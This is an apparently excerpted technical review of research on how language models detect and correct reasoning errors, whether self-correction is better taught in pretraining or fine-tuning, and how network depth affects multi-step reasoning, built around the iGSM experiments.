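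Models also find it hard to judge sums that someone else has written. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models short word problems with worked solutions and had them label each solution valid or invalid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16. Others had the right sum but gave 16 as the final answer. A model scored only if it labelled both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart correctly. For wrong sums, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 61%, Phi-3-Mini 90%, Llama-3.2-3B 88% and a math-trained version of the Qwen model 99%. Some scores depended heavily on the wording of the problem.

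The researchers then traced which parts of the models produced these judgements. All four relied heavily on attention heads that compare the numbers in the solution and respond when they don't match. This check catches the error when the equation gives 13 and the answer is 16, but misses it when both give the same wrong number. The models mostly judged the solution in their middle layers and worked out the sum in later ones, so the check came too early to use the correct result. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from later layers to earlier ones, the models became much better at finding the errors.

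Neither study tests the kind of error found in iGSM, which concerns order and not arithmetic. To recognise an unready quantity, a network has to find out which inputs the quantity needs and whether earlier lines have defined them. This partly involves matching names, which may suit attention heads better than checking sums. So a model that is bad at checking sums could still be good at noticing a missing input. The errors in *The Validation Gap* were also planted by the researchers, and the iGSM results suggest caution about such errors, because a model may recognise nearly all of them and still miss many of the ones it makes itself.

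### Error or difficulty

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the search for error signals to nine models from three families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. A linear probe on activations from the chain of thought reached an AUC of 0.95, while the models' stated confidence was uninformative. After only the first step, the probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text of that step. The paper treats this gap as evidence that the models have an awareness of error that is hidden in their text.

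The paper's main strength is that it finds the signal in nine models, which makes it hard to dismiss as a quirk of one. But the paper describes the signal as present before any error appears in the text, so at that point the probe is predicting a future error. A simpler explanation is that the probe could be picking up how hard the problem is, since the activations at the first step contain information about the whole problem, including difficulty that the wording of the step may not reveal.

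The readiness probe on iGSM controls for problem difficulty, because ready and unready quantities occur in the same problem at the same point in the solution. A comparable test on an open model would sample many solutions to one problem and compare those that contain errors with those that don't, step by step.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a way to get the labels for such a test. The method restarts an open reasoning model many times from each point in its reasoning and records how often it still reaches the correct answer. If that share collapses after a step, the model lost its chance to recover there. The paper points out that a label for the final answer alone identifies neither this step nor the type of failure, and it trains separate probes on the final answer, the share of successful restarts, and the step itself. The step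 where recovery is lost is the nearest counterpart in natural reasoning to the first wrong step in iGSM, although a model that can correct itself may reach it long after its first mistake.

It is also unclear whether models use these signals. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes an experiment that copied activations from correct reasoning into reasoning that had gone wrong. The output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero, and the paper concludes that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause the model to do anything. That conclusion goes too far, because an intervention that wrecks the output can't show what a more precise one would have done. The intervention by Bertolazzi and colleagues is more informative because it improved the models' judgements. But those were judgements of finished solutions, and a model that recognises its own mistake still has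 to find the right step.

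## Correcting errors: pretraining or fine-tuning

Retry upon regret, which leaves the network unchanged, raised accuracy only slightly. Ye and colleagues raised it far more by changing the training text so that the network learned to abandon a bad step by itself. They had little success adding this skill afterwards with LoRA, so they advise putting corrections into pretraining.

### Solutions with marked mistakes

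To make retry data, the generator takes a correct solution and inserts a mistake before each step with a fixed probability, the retry rate. A mistake consists of the word "Define", the name of a quantity that can't be computed yet, and a special signal to go back. After each mistake, the generator may insert another with the same probability, so a step can have several mistakes before it. At a retry rate of 50%, half of the steps have at least one mistake before them, and the average is one per step. The paper's version of the Central High problem has five mistakes among its six correct steps. In one of them, the solution starts to define Central High's backpacks while the number of film studios is still unknown.

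Every mistake in the retry data stops right after the name, so none contains a wrong number and no later line builds on one. Someone who makes an algebra mistake may not notice it until ten lines later, and then has to work out which lines to keep. Retry data therefore covers only the easiest kind of correction.

Ye and colleagues pretrained new networks on retry data for the same number of tokens as the networks trained on clean solutions. The mistakes use up some of those tokens, so the new networks trained on fewer problems. Their learning rate was also tuned for clean data. Despite both disadvantages, the new networks scored clearly higher. The averages in the table cover 30 tests, some of them easy enough for every network to score nearly 100%.

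| Retry rate | Medium, 23 operations, question last | Medium, 23 operations, question first | Hard, 32 operations, question last | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 77.7% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 78.8% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 81.7% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

The networks mostly didn't learn to make mistakes, despite training on so many. At a retry rate of 20%, the network went back fewer than 0.3 times per correctly solved problem. The inserted names are random, so each one is unlikely. Suppose a step has two correct names and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples show a wrong one. Each correct name then has a probability of 25% and each wrong name about 6%, so a network that always writes its most likely name will write a correct one. At a retry rate of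 50%, however, the networks went back two to four times per problem. Masking, which removes the wrong names from what the network learns to predict, reduced these retries and made little difference to accuracy.

The experiment doesn't show how retry data raises accuracy. The networks may make the same mistakes as before and then correct them. They may also make better choices the first time, because the back signal marks which quantities aren't ready during training, which clean solutions never do explicitly. At a retry rate of 20%, accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations rose by 14 percentage points. Even 0.3 retries per correct solution would be enough for corrections to explain the whole gain, but that doesn't show that they do. Researchers could find out by forbidding the back signal during testing. If accuracy stayed high, the networks would mainly be learning from retry data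 which quantities are ready, and the gain would be weak evidence about self-correction in larger models.

### Fake mistakes

No existing program can insert guaranteed mistakes into ordinary math text, so Ye and colleagues tried a simpler method that requires no understanding of the solution. It inserts the name of a randomly chosen later step too early, then adds the back signal. The networks averaged 94.1%, 95.5% and 95.1% at insertion rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, close to the results with real mistakes. At 50%, the average fell to 74.6%, far below the result of pretraining on error-free data.

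The likely cause is that some of the steps marked as mistakes are correct. The first two steps of the Central High solution only read off the numbers 17 and 13, so either could come first. The simple recipe can insert the second name before the first and mark it as wrong. At low rates a network rarely trains on such examples, but at 50% it may learn to reject correct steps. Masking didn't help (the average was 73.1%), which fits this explanation, because a masked network still trains on the misplaced back signals.

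Another variant took names from anywhere in the problem, so it could also insert distractors. Its best average was 93.5%, which fell to 88.9% at a 50% mistake rate. A seemingly small change in how the mistakes are chosen can remove much of the benefit. Ye and colleagues suggest that developers could have a language model rewrite math text to include easily generated mistakes. Their results give reason for caution about how many to include, since a language model can't guarantee that its intended mistakes are actually wrong either.

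### Adding the skill later

The stronger claim in Part 2.2 is about when to train on retry data. Ye and colleagues took networks pretrained on clean solutions and fine-tuned them on data with a 20% retry rate. For LoRA, they varied the rank, which sets the size of the trained additions, from 4 to 256. The table shows average accuracy over the same 30 tests.

| Training | Without masking | With masking |
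|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining only | 91.8% | |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA of rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA of rank 16 | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA of rank 128 | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA of rank 256 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Clean pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 96.9% | 96.9% |

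The best LoRA result closed about a quarter of the gap between clean pretraining and pretraining on retry data, and the smallest LoRA additions made the network worse. Ye and colleagues conclude that error correction is very different from ordinary reasoning, and that a network can't acquire it through LoRA after clean pretraining, though it can acquire error detection that way. They conjecture that a network has to revise its internal computations to find an alternative after a mistake, and that learning to do this takes large changes to the weights.

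Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, worked very well. A network with no corrections in its pretraining data ended up slightly ahead of one that trained on them from the start. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain this, since doubling the training in Puduppully and colleagues' replication hardly improved accuracy on long problems. Ye and colleagues reply that full fine-tuning on this scale is really continued pretraining. It used as much retry data as the original pretraining had used clean data, and pretraining on retry data for twice as long did just as well or better. That is a fair point about the amount of training required. But the network clearly could learn to correct itself after pretraining on clean data, so the experiment is much better evidence about the limits of LoRA than about when a network must first see corrections.

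Even the claim about LoRA has an exception in the published figures. On hard problems with the question last and then resampled, the clean network scored 91.4% and every LoRA variant beat it, with scores from 92.7% to 96.5%. The network pretrained on retry data scored 95.6%. The LoRA networks did worst on the longest problems, where rank 4 without masking cut accuracy from 84.0% to 71.9%. So LoRA taught the networks something useful from retry data but, at small ranks, also made them worse at problems longer than those in training, and the average combines both effects.

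### Was LoRA given a fair chance?

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, tests when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA usually does on the small and medium-sized datasets that developers normally use after pretraining. LoRA falls behind under several conditions, and the iGSM experiment seems to have met most of them.

How well LoRA works depends on where the additions go. In the company's tests, it did much worse when the additions covered only the attention matrices than when they covered the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. More trainable weights didn't make up for this. Ye and colleagues put their additions on two of the attention matrices in each layer and on the input embedding. They describe rank 256 as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning because the network is only 768 numbers wide. But in GPT-2's design, those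 two matrices hold only a sixth of a layer's weights, while the feed-forward blocks, which hold two-thirds, stayed frozen.

The learning rate may have been wrong too. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues used the same rate for both, half their pretraining rate, because they said LoRA typically needs a smaller one. They report that the training curve had levelled off by the end, but their schedule also reduced the learning rate almost to zero, which flattens any training curve.

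The amount of data also matters. On medium problems, the LoRA runs used as many tokens as pretraining, about 39 billion. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and math, including continued pretraining on about 20 billion tokens. Thinking Machines cites this paper for the view that LoRA falls behind when training resembles pretraining, because the data exceed what the additions can store. With unmasked retry data, the network also uses some of that limited capacity to predict random wrong names, which may be why masking helped the smallest additions most.

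These findings come from Llama and Qwen models with a billion or more weights, and mostly from measurements of prediction error, so they may not hold exactly for a network with 100 million. Still, they offer an explanation for the failure that is unrelated to error correction. A useful control would be to train the clean network on a different new skill, with the same LoRA settings and a similar amount of data. If that failed too, it would suggest that the problem was LoRA rather than error correction.

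### Corrections in ordinary text

The advice to put corrections into pretraining is based on the assumption that ordinary pretraining text contains hardly any. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, OpenWebMath and FineMath. They looked for four habits, including verification (checking a result) and backtracking (dropping an approach that fails). Both were infrequent, which partly supports the assumption. But a large corpus could still contain many corrections. If they made up one token in 100,000 of a four-trillion-token corpus, a model would train on 40 million tokens of them.

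*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether such text is enough. The company's researchers used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model released at many stages of pretraining, in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They took worked solutions to problems from GSM8K and five other collections, had a large model insert small errors that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let OLMo-2 continue. On GSM8K, every checkpoint reached the right answer at least once. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining computation (correlation 0.84). In response to one solution, a checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens, about as many as a medium iGSM network, generated the objection that 42.6 is not a whole number. The researchers write that they were surprised to see so much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web data.

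The test counts any right answer as reflection, so a model that ignores the faulty solution and starts again gets full credit, and a model that simply improves at math will score higher. The word "Wait," hints to the model that something is wrong. Without it, accuracy still rose during pretraining, but the models seldom mentioned the error.

The models were much worse at correcting their own errors. This test used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. On GSM8K, 28 of the 40 checkpoints corrected at least one of their answers, and accuracy was only weakly correlated with computation (0.26). How often the models stated that something was wrong was much more strongly correlated with computation (0.75). This looks like the gap between detecting and correcting errors that Ye and colleagues describe, but every initial answer in this test was wrong, so a model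 that always reported a mistake would appear to detect errors perfectly.

These results point to a confound in testing the LoRA claim on an open model. The claim is about a network whose pretraining contained no corrections, but open models have trained on forum arguments, errata and debugging sessions. If LoRA makes an open model correct itself, it may only bring out a skill the model had already learned in pretraining. Such a result can't refute the claim, but it can show that the claim doesn't apply to the models people use, which matters more for the advice.

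### Fine-tuning that works

The clearest result of this kind comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025). Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning, placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. For example, a model may correct a user who asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. If the wrong answer is instead inserted as if the model had just written it, the same model may stop there without correcting the error.

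Tsui measures this difference as a blind spot, which is 1 minus the ratio of the two accuracies. A model that recovers from 60% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of those in its own answers has a blind spot of 67%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy after an error in its own answer rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's. A single word can't teach a model a new skill, so these models must already have been able to correct such errors.

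Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, all written by a reasoning model and none longer than 1,024 tokens. They total at most 5.4 million tokens, compared with 39 billion for the LoRA runs on medium iGSM problems. The blind spot shrank by 76%, and not only because the model got worse at correcting users, since it also got better at correcting itself. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, the original blind spot of 97% implies that the model recovered from at most 3% of the errors in its own answers. After fine-tuning, it recovered from 36%. More than 98% of the training examples weren't about math, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself.

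This result contradicts the advice against fine-tuning more directly than any other. A small amount of LoRA fine-tuning achieved in an open model what a very large amount failed to achieve in the iGSM networks, most likely because of the confound.

However, Tsui's main figures come from planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They may have been unable to catch the rest, or they may have had the ability and not used it. The benchmark therefore shows that fine-tuning can activate error correction, but not how many real mistakes this would fix.

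Larger amounts of fine-tuning have similar effects. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models on 600,000 pieces of reasoning that included corrections, and Tsui found that the resulting models' blind spots were on average 84% smaller than those of the original models. In a more controlled comparison, *First Try Matters* (2025) varied how much checking the training examples contained by cutting long solutions off after one to six reflections, while keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on solutions with more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer answers. This is evidence that fine-tuning on such text helps, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the models corrected more mistakes. As with retry data, they may have made fewer to begin with.

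### Results that don't test the claim

In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues made the reasoning model s1 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only about 1,000 long solutions. They updated all the weights, so s1's success isn't evidence about LoRA. The training set also contains fewer corrections than its reputation suggests. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in several datasets and found none in at least half of the examples in a later version of s1's data. In two larger reasoning datasets, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

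Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA with reinforcement learning in *Tina*. For about nine dollars, they raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights on the 2024 AIME problems from 23% to 43%, or from 7 to 13 of the 30 problems. But DeepSeek had already fine-tuned that model on R1's reasoning, which contains plenty of corrections. Wang and colleagues suspect that LoRA mainly adapts the format of the reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. If they are right, *Tina* shows that LoRA works well on a model that can already correct itself, which Ye and colleagues did not dispute.

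Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments come closer, because they began with a base model, Qwen3-8B. LoRA and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically, and both produced backtracking and self-checking. Reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per attempt, roughly whether the answer was right, so even a tiny LoRA adapter can store what it learns. But the company notes that Qwen's developers included data in pretraining to improve math performance, which makes it hard to tell what any later training added.

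### Fine-tuning that fails

Some attempts to teach open models to correct their errors have failed. The closest copy of the retry experiment is *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), which tested three open models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on multiplication and sudoku. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each model. The only difference was that some of one version's training solutions contained an inserted error, followed by a short exclamation ("AH!") and the correct step. They chose errors similar to those the models tended to make, and masked them. This did not produce self-correction. More elaborate ways of placing the errors didn't help, and neither did giving the exclamation and the corrected step more weight in training.

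This negative result fits the claim that correction is hard to add after pretraining. It also weakens the case for retry data, because no version was pretrained on the inserted errors, which might have failed at that stage too. Tsui may have succeeded because the training examples were corrections that a reasoning model wrote while solving problems, whereas a program inserted the corrections here.

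*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on written corrections is prone to distribution shift and to a collapse in the model's behaviour. Distribution shift here means that the mistakes in the training examples differ from those the model makes itself, so it can learn to repair the mistakes in the examples and still miss its own. The 2024 work therefore used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The 2026 paper describes training smaller models in stages to strengthen their step-by-step reasoning and to replace a wrong step before they continue. The stated reason is that detecting an error and revising it are both hard, and a model that reasons poorly gets confusing signals when it has to learn both together.

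The retry data in iGSM contain exactly the mistake that the networks make most often, so there is little distribution shift. Mistakes in ordinary math also include arithmetic slips, misread sentences and wrong assumptions. The synthetic result therefore probably overstates how much inserted errors would help on ordinary math, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

Even strong reasoning models have trouble correcting their own mistakes. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took attempts by four such models that had ended in a wrong answer, and cut each one off at a point chosen by a small trained component with 130,000 weights. Inserting an instruction into the model's reasoning at that point did not reliably redirect the model. Putting the same instruction in a new user message did change the model's course, and average accuracy rose in every setting they tried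 on six math benchmarks, without any change to the reasoning models' weights. As in Tsui's tests, the models could do better than they did, and it mattered whether the prompt to reconsider came from outside. But a word like "Wait" works much better on planted errors than the inserted instructions did on the models' own errors.

### What pretraining still contributes

The best support for the advice comes from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The same reinforcement learning took Qwen-2.5-3B to about 60% accuracy but Llama-3.2-3B to only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already verified and backtracked much more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does on successful attempts, so it can't strengthen backtracking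 in a model that never backtracks.

The researchers then gave Llama these habits by fine-tuning it briefly on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. Solutions padded with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the extra length didn't explain the improvement. This again contradicts the advice against fine-tuning, at least when reinforcement learning follows.

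Changing the pretraining text also worked. Gandhi and colleagues selected web documents that showed the habits, had a language model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this model also reached Qwen's level. A control model, trained on the same amount of similar text with few of the habits, improved little. So the content of the training text matters, as Ye and colleagues argue. But 8.3 million tokens is a tiny addition at the end of pretraining, about the size of a fine-tuning set, so the result blurs the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning on which their advice depends.

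For developers, the choice between the two stages now looks less important than Part 2.2 suggests. Models trained on natural text learn some error correction from ordinary pretraining, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can make them correct errors much more often. Richer pretraining text may still give later training a better starting point. Supporting the advice in Part 2.2 would require comparing the same corrections in pretraining and in fine-tuning with equal compute, and none of these experiments does that. *RetrySQL* (2025) shows that the method can be applied to a model trained on natural data. It describes training OpenCoder, an open code model, on the reasoning behind database queries, where the same kind of back signal marks wrong steps.

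To test the narrower claim about LoRA without the confound, researchers could filter as many corrections as possible out of an open corpus, pretrain one model on the filtered text and another on the original, and then apply Tsui's small LoRA run to both. If only the model trained on the original text learned to correct itself, Ye and colleagues would be right that LoRA can't create the skill, and the few corrections already on the web would explain why open models don't need LoRA to create it.

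## Depth and the length of reasoning

Each layer of a transformer can build on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers, or depth, limits how many dependent steps the network can carry out before it writes a token. Width, the number of activations each layer computes per token, limits how much the network can do in parallel. An influential 2020 OpenAI study found that a language model's performance depends mainly on its total number of weights and only weakly on its shape. Ye and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning is an exception, for which depth is crucial.

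### Four layers against twenty

They trained networks with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers on iGSM, each at two sizes. The smaller size has about as many weights as GPT-2 small, and the larger has about twice as many. To keep the size fixed, they made the deeper networks narrower. At the smaller size, the width falls from 1,344 with 4 layers to 576 with 20, and at the larger size from 1,920 to 832. The table shows accuracy on hard problems with 32 operations and the question at the end, along with the average over all 26 tests in the comparison.

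| Layers | Larger size, 32 operations | Larger size, average | Smaller size, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.3% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 82.6% | 91.3% | 90.3% |
| 12 | 88.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| 16 | 89.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 94.0% |

The 4-layer network of the larger size solved 27.3% of the problems with 32 operations, while a 20-layer network with half as many weights solved 87.4%. An 8-layer network of the smaller size achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement, solving 82.2%. Going from 8 to 20 layers still cut the failures by more than a quarter, from 17.8% to 12.6%.

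The 27.3% figure probably exaggerates the weakness of shallow networks. Doubling the size raised the average at every other depth, but with 4 layers it lowered the average from 72.2% to 68.6%. A wider network can in principle do everything a narrower one can, so the wide 4-layer network may have trained badly. It also did much better when the question came first, solving 53.2% of the problems with 32 operations. In that order, a network can relate each sentence to the question as it processes the sentence, instead of having to relate them all at the end.

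Open models are much deeper than this. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 of them, and only two have fewer than 16 layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32, and the Llama-3.3-70B that Qu and Gomes studied has 80. The most dramatic iGSM differences therefore occur at depths that developers rarely use, and they are little help in choosing between 32 layers and 64. Open models don't necessarily have layers to spare, though, because a natural-text model also needs layers for work that iGSM hardly requires, such as assembling word fragments into meanings.

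### What the extra layers do

To find out why depth helps, Ye and colleagues applied their probe for necessary quantities at every layer instead of only the last. They grouped these quantities by how many steps they are from the question, from one to eight. In the Central High problem, the number of film studios is one step away, because the answer depends on it directly. The number of school daypacks in each dance studio is two steps away, because the number of film studios depends on it.

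Lower layers identified nearby quantities well, but only higher layers were accurate for distant ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the network works backwards from the question layer by layer, first finding the quantities the answer depends on, then the quantities those depend on, and so on. A network with too few layers would then not reach the most distant quantities, which would explain why shallow networks fail on long problems.

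The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Every quantity in this test was necessary, so a probe biased towards "needed" would score well even if it couldn't distinguish needed quantities from distractors. A stronger test would be to disturb a middle layer and check whether the network then drops the distant quantities.

Even if the explanation is right, a network may cover several steps per layer. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, using sequences of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet. The network has to find the previous occurrence of the last letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this 32 times. A 6-layer transformer gave the right final letter 99.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a 2-layer one and at least 25% for guessing.

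Six layers are enough for 32 hops if each layer after the first doubles the network's reach. The first layer links every letter to the one a single hop away. The second joins two such links into a double hop, and the next four layers reach 4, 8, 16 and 32 hops. The required depth can therefore grow much more slowly than the length of the chain, though this doesn't show that trained networks use this method.

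### The disclaimers and Davis's objection

Ye and colleagues qualify their claim in two ways. They argue, but don't test, that a network needs less depth if its training solutions spell out the backward planning, and they add that ordinary math solutions often omit such planning. They also say that *t* steps of hidden reasoning don't necessarily require *t* layers, since a single layer may perform several steps, perhaps less accurately. They give no formula for the required depth because it depends heavily on the data.

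Davis argues that if long reasoning required more layers, the consequences would be startling, because no transformer of reasonable depth could write a long proof, a scientific analysis or a legal brief. But the claim doesn't go that far, so he thinks the disclaimers "entirely vitiate" it for large language models as people use them.

This objection treats a comparison between shallow and deep networks as a limit. The claim is about the hidden computation behind each written step, and a thousand-line proof may need very little of it at any one line. The only disclaimer Davis quotes is that eight steps can take fewer than eight layers, which hardly weakens the claim because it doesn't shrink the gap between shallow and deep networks.

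The disclaimer about written planning weakens the finding about depth much more. It makes the benefit of depth depend on what the training solutions leave out, and iGSM solutions leave out all of the planning. Davis is therefore right that the finding may not matter much for models in actual use, but the reason is this disclaimer, which he doesn't quote.

### Models that write out their planning

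After a model writes down an intermediate result, it can use all its layers again to build on that result. For example, once a 12-layer network writes that the number of film studios is required, it can use all 12 layers again to determine what that number depends on.

iGSM solutions are chains of thought too, but they spell out only the calculations, so depth still mattered. For models trained to write long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, which can also plan in the text, the condition under which Ye and colleagues found their effect holds only in part, if at all.

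Written reasoning can make up for much of a model's missing depth. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports how a Qwen model with 32 billion weights did on MATH with and without written steps, using the number of equations as a rough measure of a problem's depth. Without written steps, accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems of depth one to 15.4% on those of depth seven or more. With them, it stayed between 82% and 88% at every depth, and the model wrote an average of 839 tokens for the deepest problems, compared with 558 for the shallowest. Problems with more equations are probably harder in other ways too, so depth may not explain the whole decline. Still, the same layers handled a much wider range of problems when the model could write out its steps.

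Models that write out their reasoning still struggle with longer chains. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a test of six strong models on generated logic problems with reasoning depths from 4 to 32. All six got worse as depth increased, with GPT-4o close to chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. After reinforcement learning on such problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 40% at depth 28. Only one of the six matched it, a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. Suitable training made up for a hundredfold difference in size on this task, so a model's failure on long chains is poor evidence that it has too few layers.

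### Equal size, different depth

Research on natural-text models bears on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does a deeper model do better than a shallower one with the same number of weights?
- Does a trained model rely more on its later layers when a problem is harder?
- Would a model's training loss reveal either of these effects?

The answers can differ, because a deeper model might be better at everything and still use its layers the same way for easy and hard problems.

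An early comparison of models of equal size but different depth gave a curve much like the one for iGSM. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, pretrained models with 41, 134 and 374 million weights on about 131 billion tokens of web text. At each size, they narrowed the feed-forward blocks as they added layers. They then fine-tuned the models on four tasks that require models to combine familiar elements in new ways. In one, a model has to analyse a sentence with "hedgehog" as its object after training on sentences that use the word only as a subject.

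Deeper models generally did better, but accuracy levelled off after 4 to 6 layers on this task and after 2 to 4 on two others. Even the deepest models failed systematically when the structure of the sentence was new, rather than just the position of a word. Petty and colleagues concluded that developers could make models faster by using fewer layers than usual, without losing performance. But these tasks involve grammar and database queries, and none requires tracing a chain of twenty quantities.

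The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two larger models, one with 36 layers and the other with 9. Both have 1.01 billion weights and use the same amount of compute. The deeper model was consistently better, but the developers haven't established at what depth the benefit ends. Nine layers is very few for a model of this size, so the benefit could level off soon beyond 9.

The closest natural-text counterpart to the iGSM comparison is an experiment by Chen and Wei (2026) in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*. They trained a deep, narrow model with 256 layers and a shallow, wide one with 64, each with 3 billion weights, on 250 billion tokens. (The paper gives the depths as 512 and 128 because it counts attention and feed-forward parts separately.) The two models had similar average scores, but the deeper one did better on GSM8K and on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. This supports Ye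 and colleagues' claim at depths far beyond any they tried. But the experiment compared only one pair of models, and the two trained at different learning rates.

Very deep models are also hard to train, which can hide the benefit of depth. Chen and Wei introduced KEEL, a design that changes how a layer's output combines with its input. In models with 512 layers in the usual sense, KEEL raised accuracy on GSM8K from 49.8% to 58.6%. A deep model that does badly may therefore have a training problem rather than too many layers.

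Width matters more than depth on some tasks. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compares small models of equal size on a task in which they reason through internal activations instead of written words. Versions with 2 and 4 layers scored above 90%, while those with 8 and 12 layers scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower. The deeper versions had to be much narrower to stay the same size, and losing that width seems to have hurt performance more than the extra layers helped.

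### Depth without extra weights

Saunshi and colleagues added depth without making the layers narrower by using a looped transformer, which passes the activations through the same layers several times. A 4-layer model looped six times does 24 layers' worth of sequential work with the weights of only 4.

They first tried this on their own version of iGSM, which uses symbols instead of English, arithmetic modulo 7, and dependency chains at most four steps deep. A 1-layer network solved 24.5% of the problems, while an 8-layer network solved 73.2%. Looping the single layer eight times also gave 73.2% with an eighth of the weights, so the gain on these problems came from the additional sequential steps rather than the extra weights. An ordinary 4-layer network reached 71.3%, so going beyond four layers helped little, as one might expect when no chain is longer than four steps.

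The researchers then repeated the comparison on natural text, making theirs one of the few studies to cover both settings. They trained models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, starting from a 24-layer design with about a billion weights. The table gives results for some of the models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The last column covers simple reasoning tests, such as finding *d* when *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a* and *d* = *b*.

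| Layers | Passes through them | Perplexity | Questions answered from memory | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 | 1 | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 | 2 | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 6 | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

Looping the 4-layer model raised its score on word problems from 9.7% to 24.8% without adding weights. The 12-layer model, run twice, outscored the full 24-layer model on these problems despite having half as many weights. Looping improved memory much less, presumably because facts have to be stored in weights. This is the best evidence that the synthetic finding carries over to natural text, since the same change helped in both settings and helped reasoning most.

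The comparison is somewhat unfair to the shallow models, because every extra pass takes more computation. Extra depth also seems to bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 to 24 ordinary layers, which also doubled the weights, added only 2.6 percentage points on word problems. Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling added about the same amount.

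Looped models can also appear to use more depth than they do. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examines a model with 543 million weights that runs two blocks of layers four times. Its predictions improved steadily with more iterations. But performance hardly changed in a control that always applied the blocks eight times and varied only how many iterations were distinct, so most of the apparent gain didn't come from deeper computation. Running a trained model for fewer iterations than it had in training can therefore overstate the benefit of depth. Saunshi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each number of loops.

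### Which layers a harder problem uses

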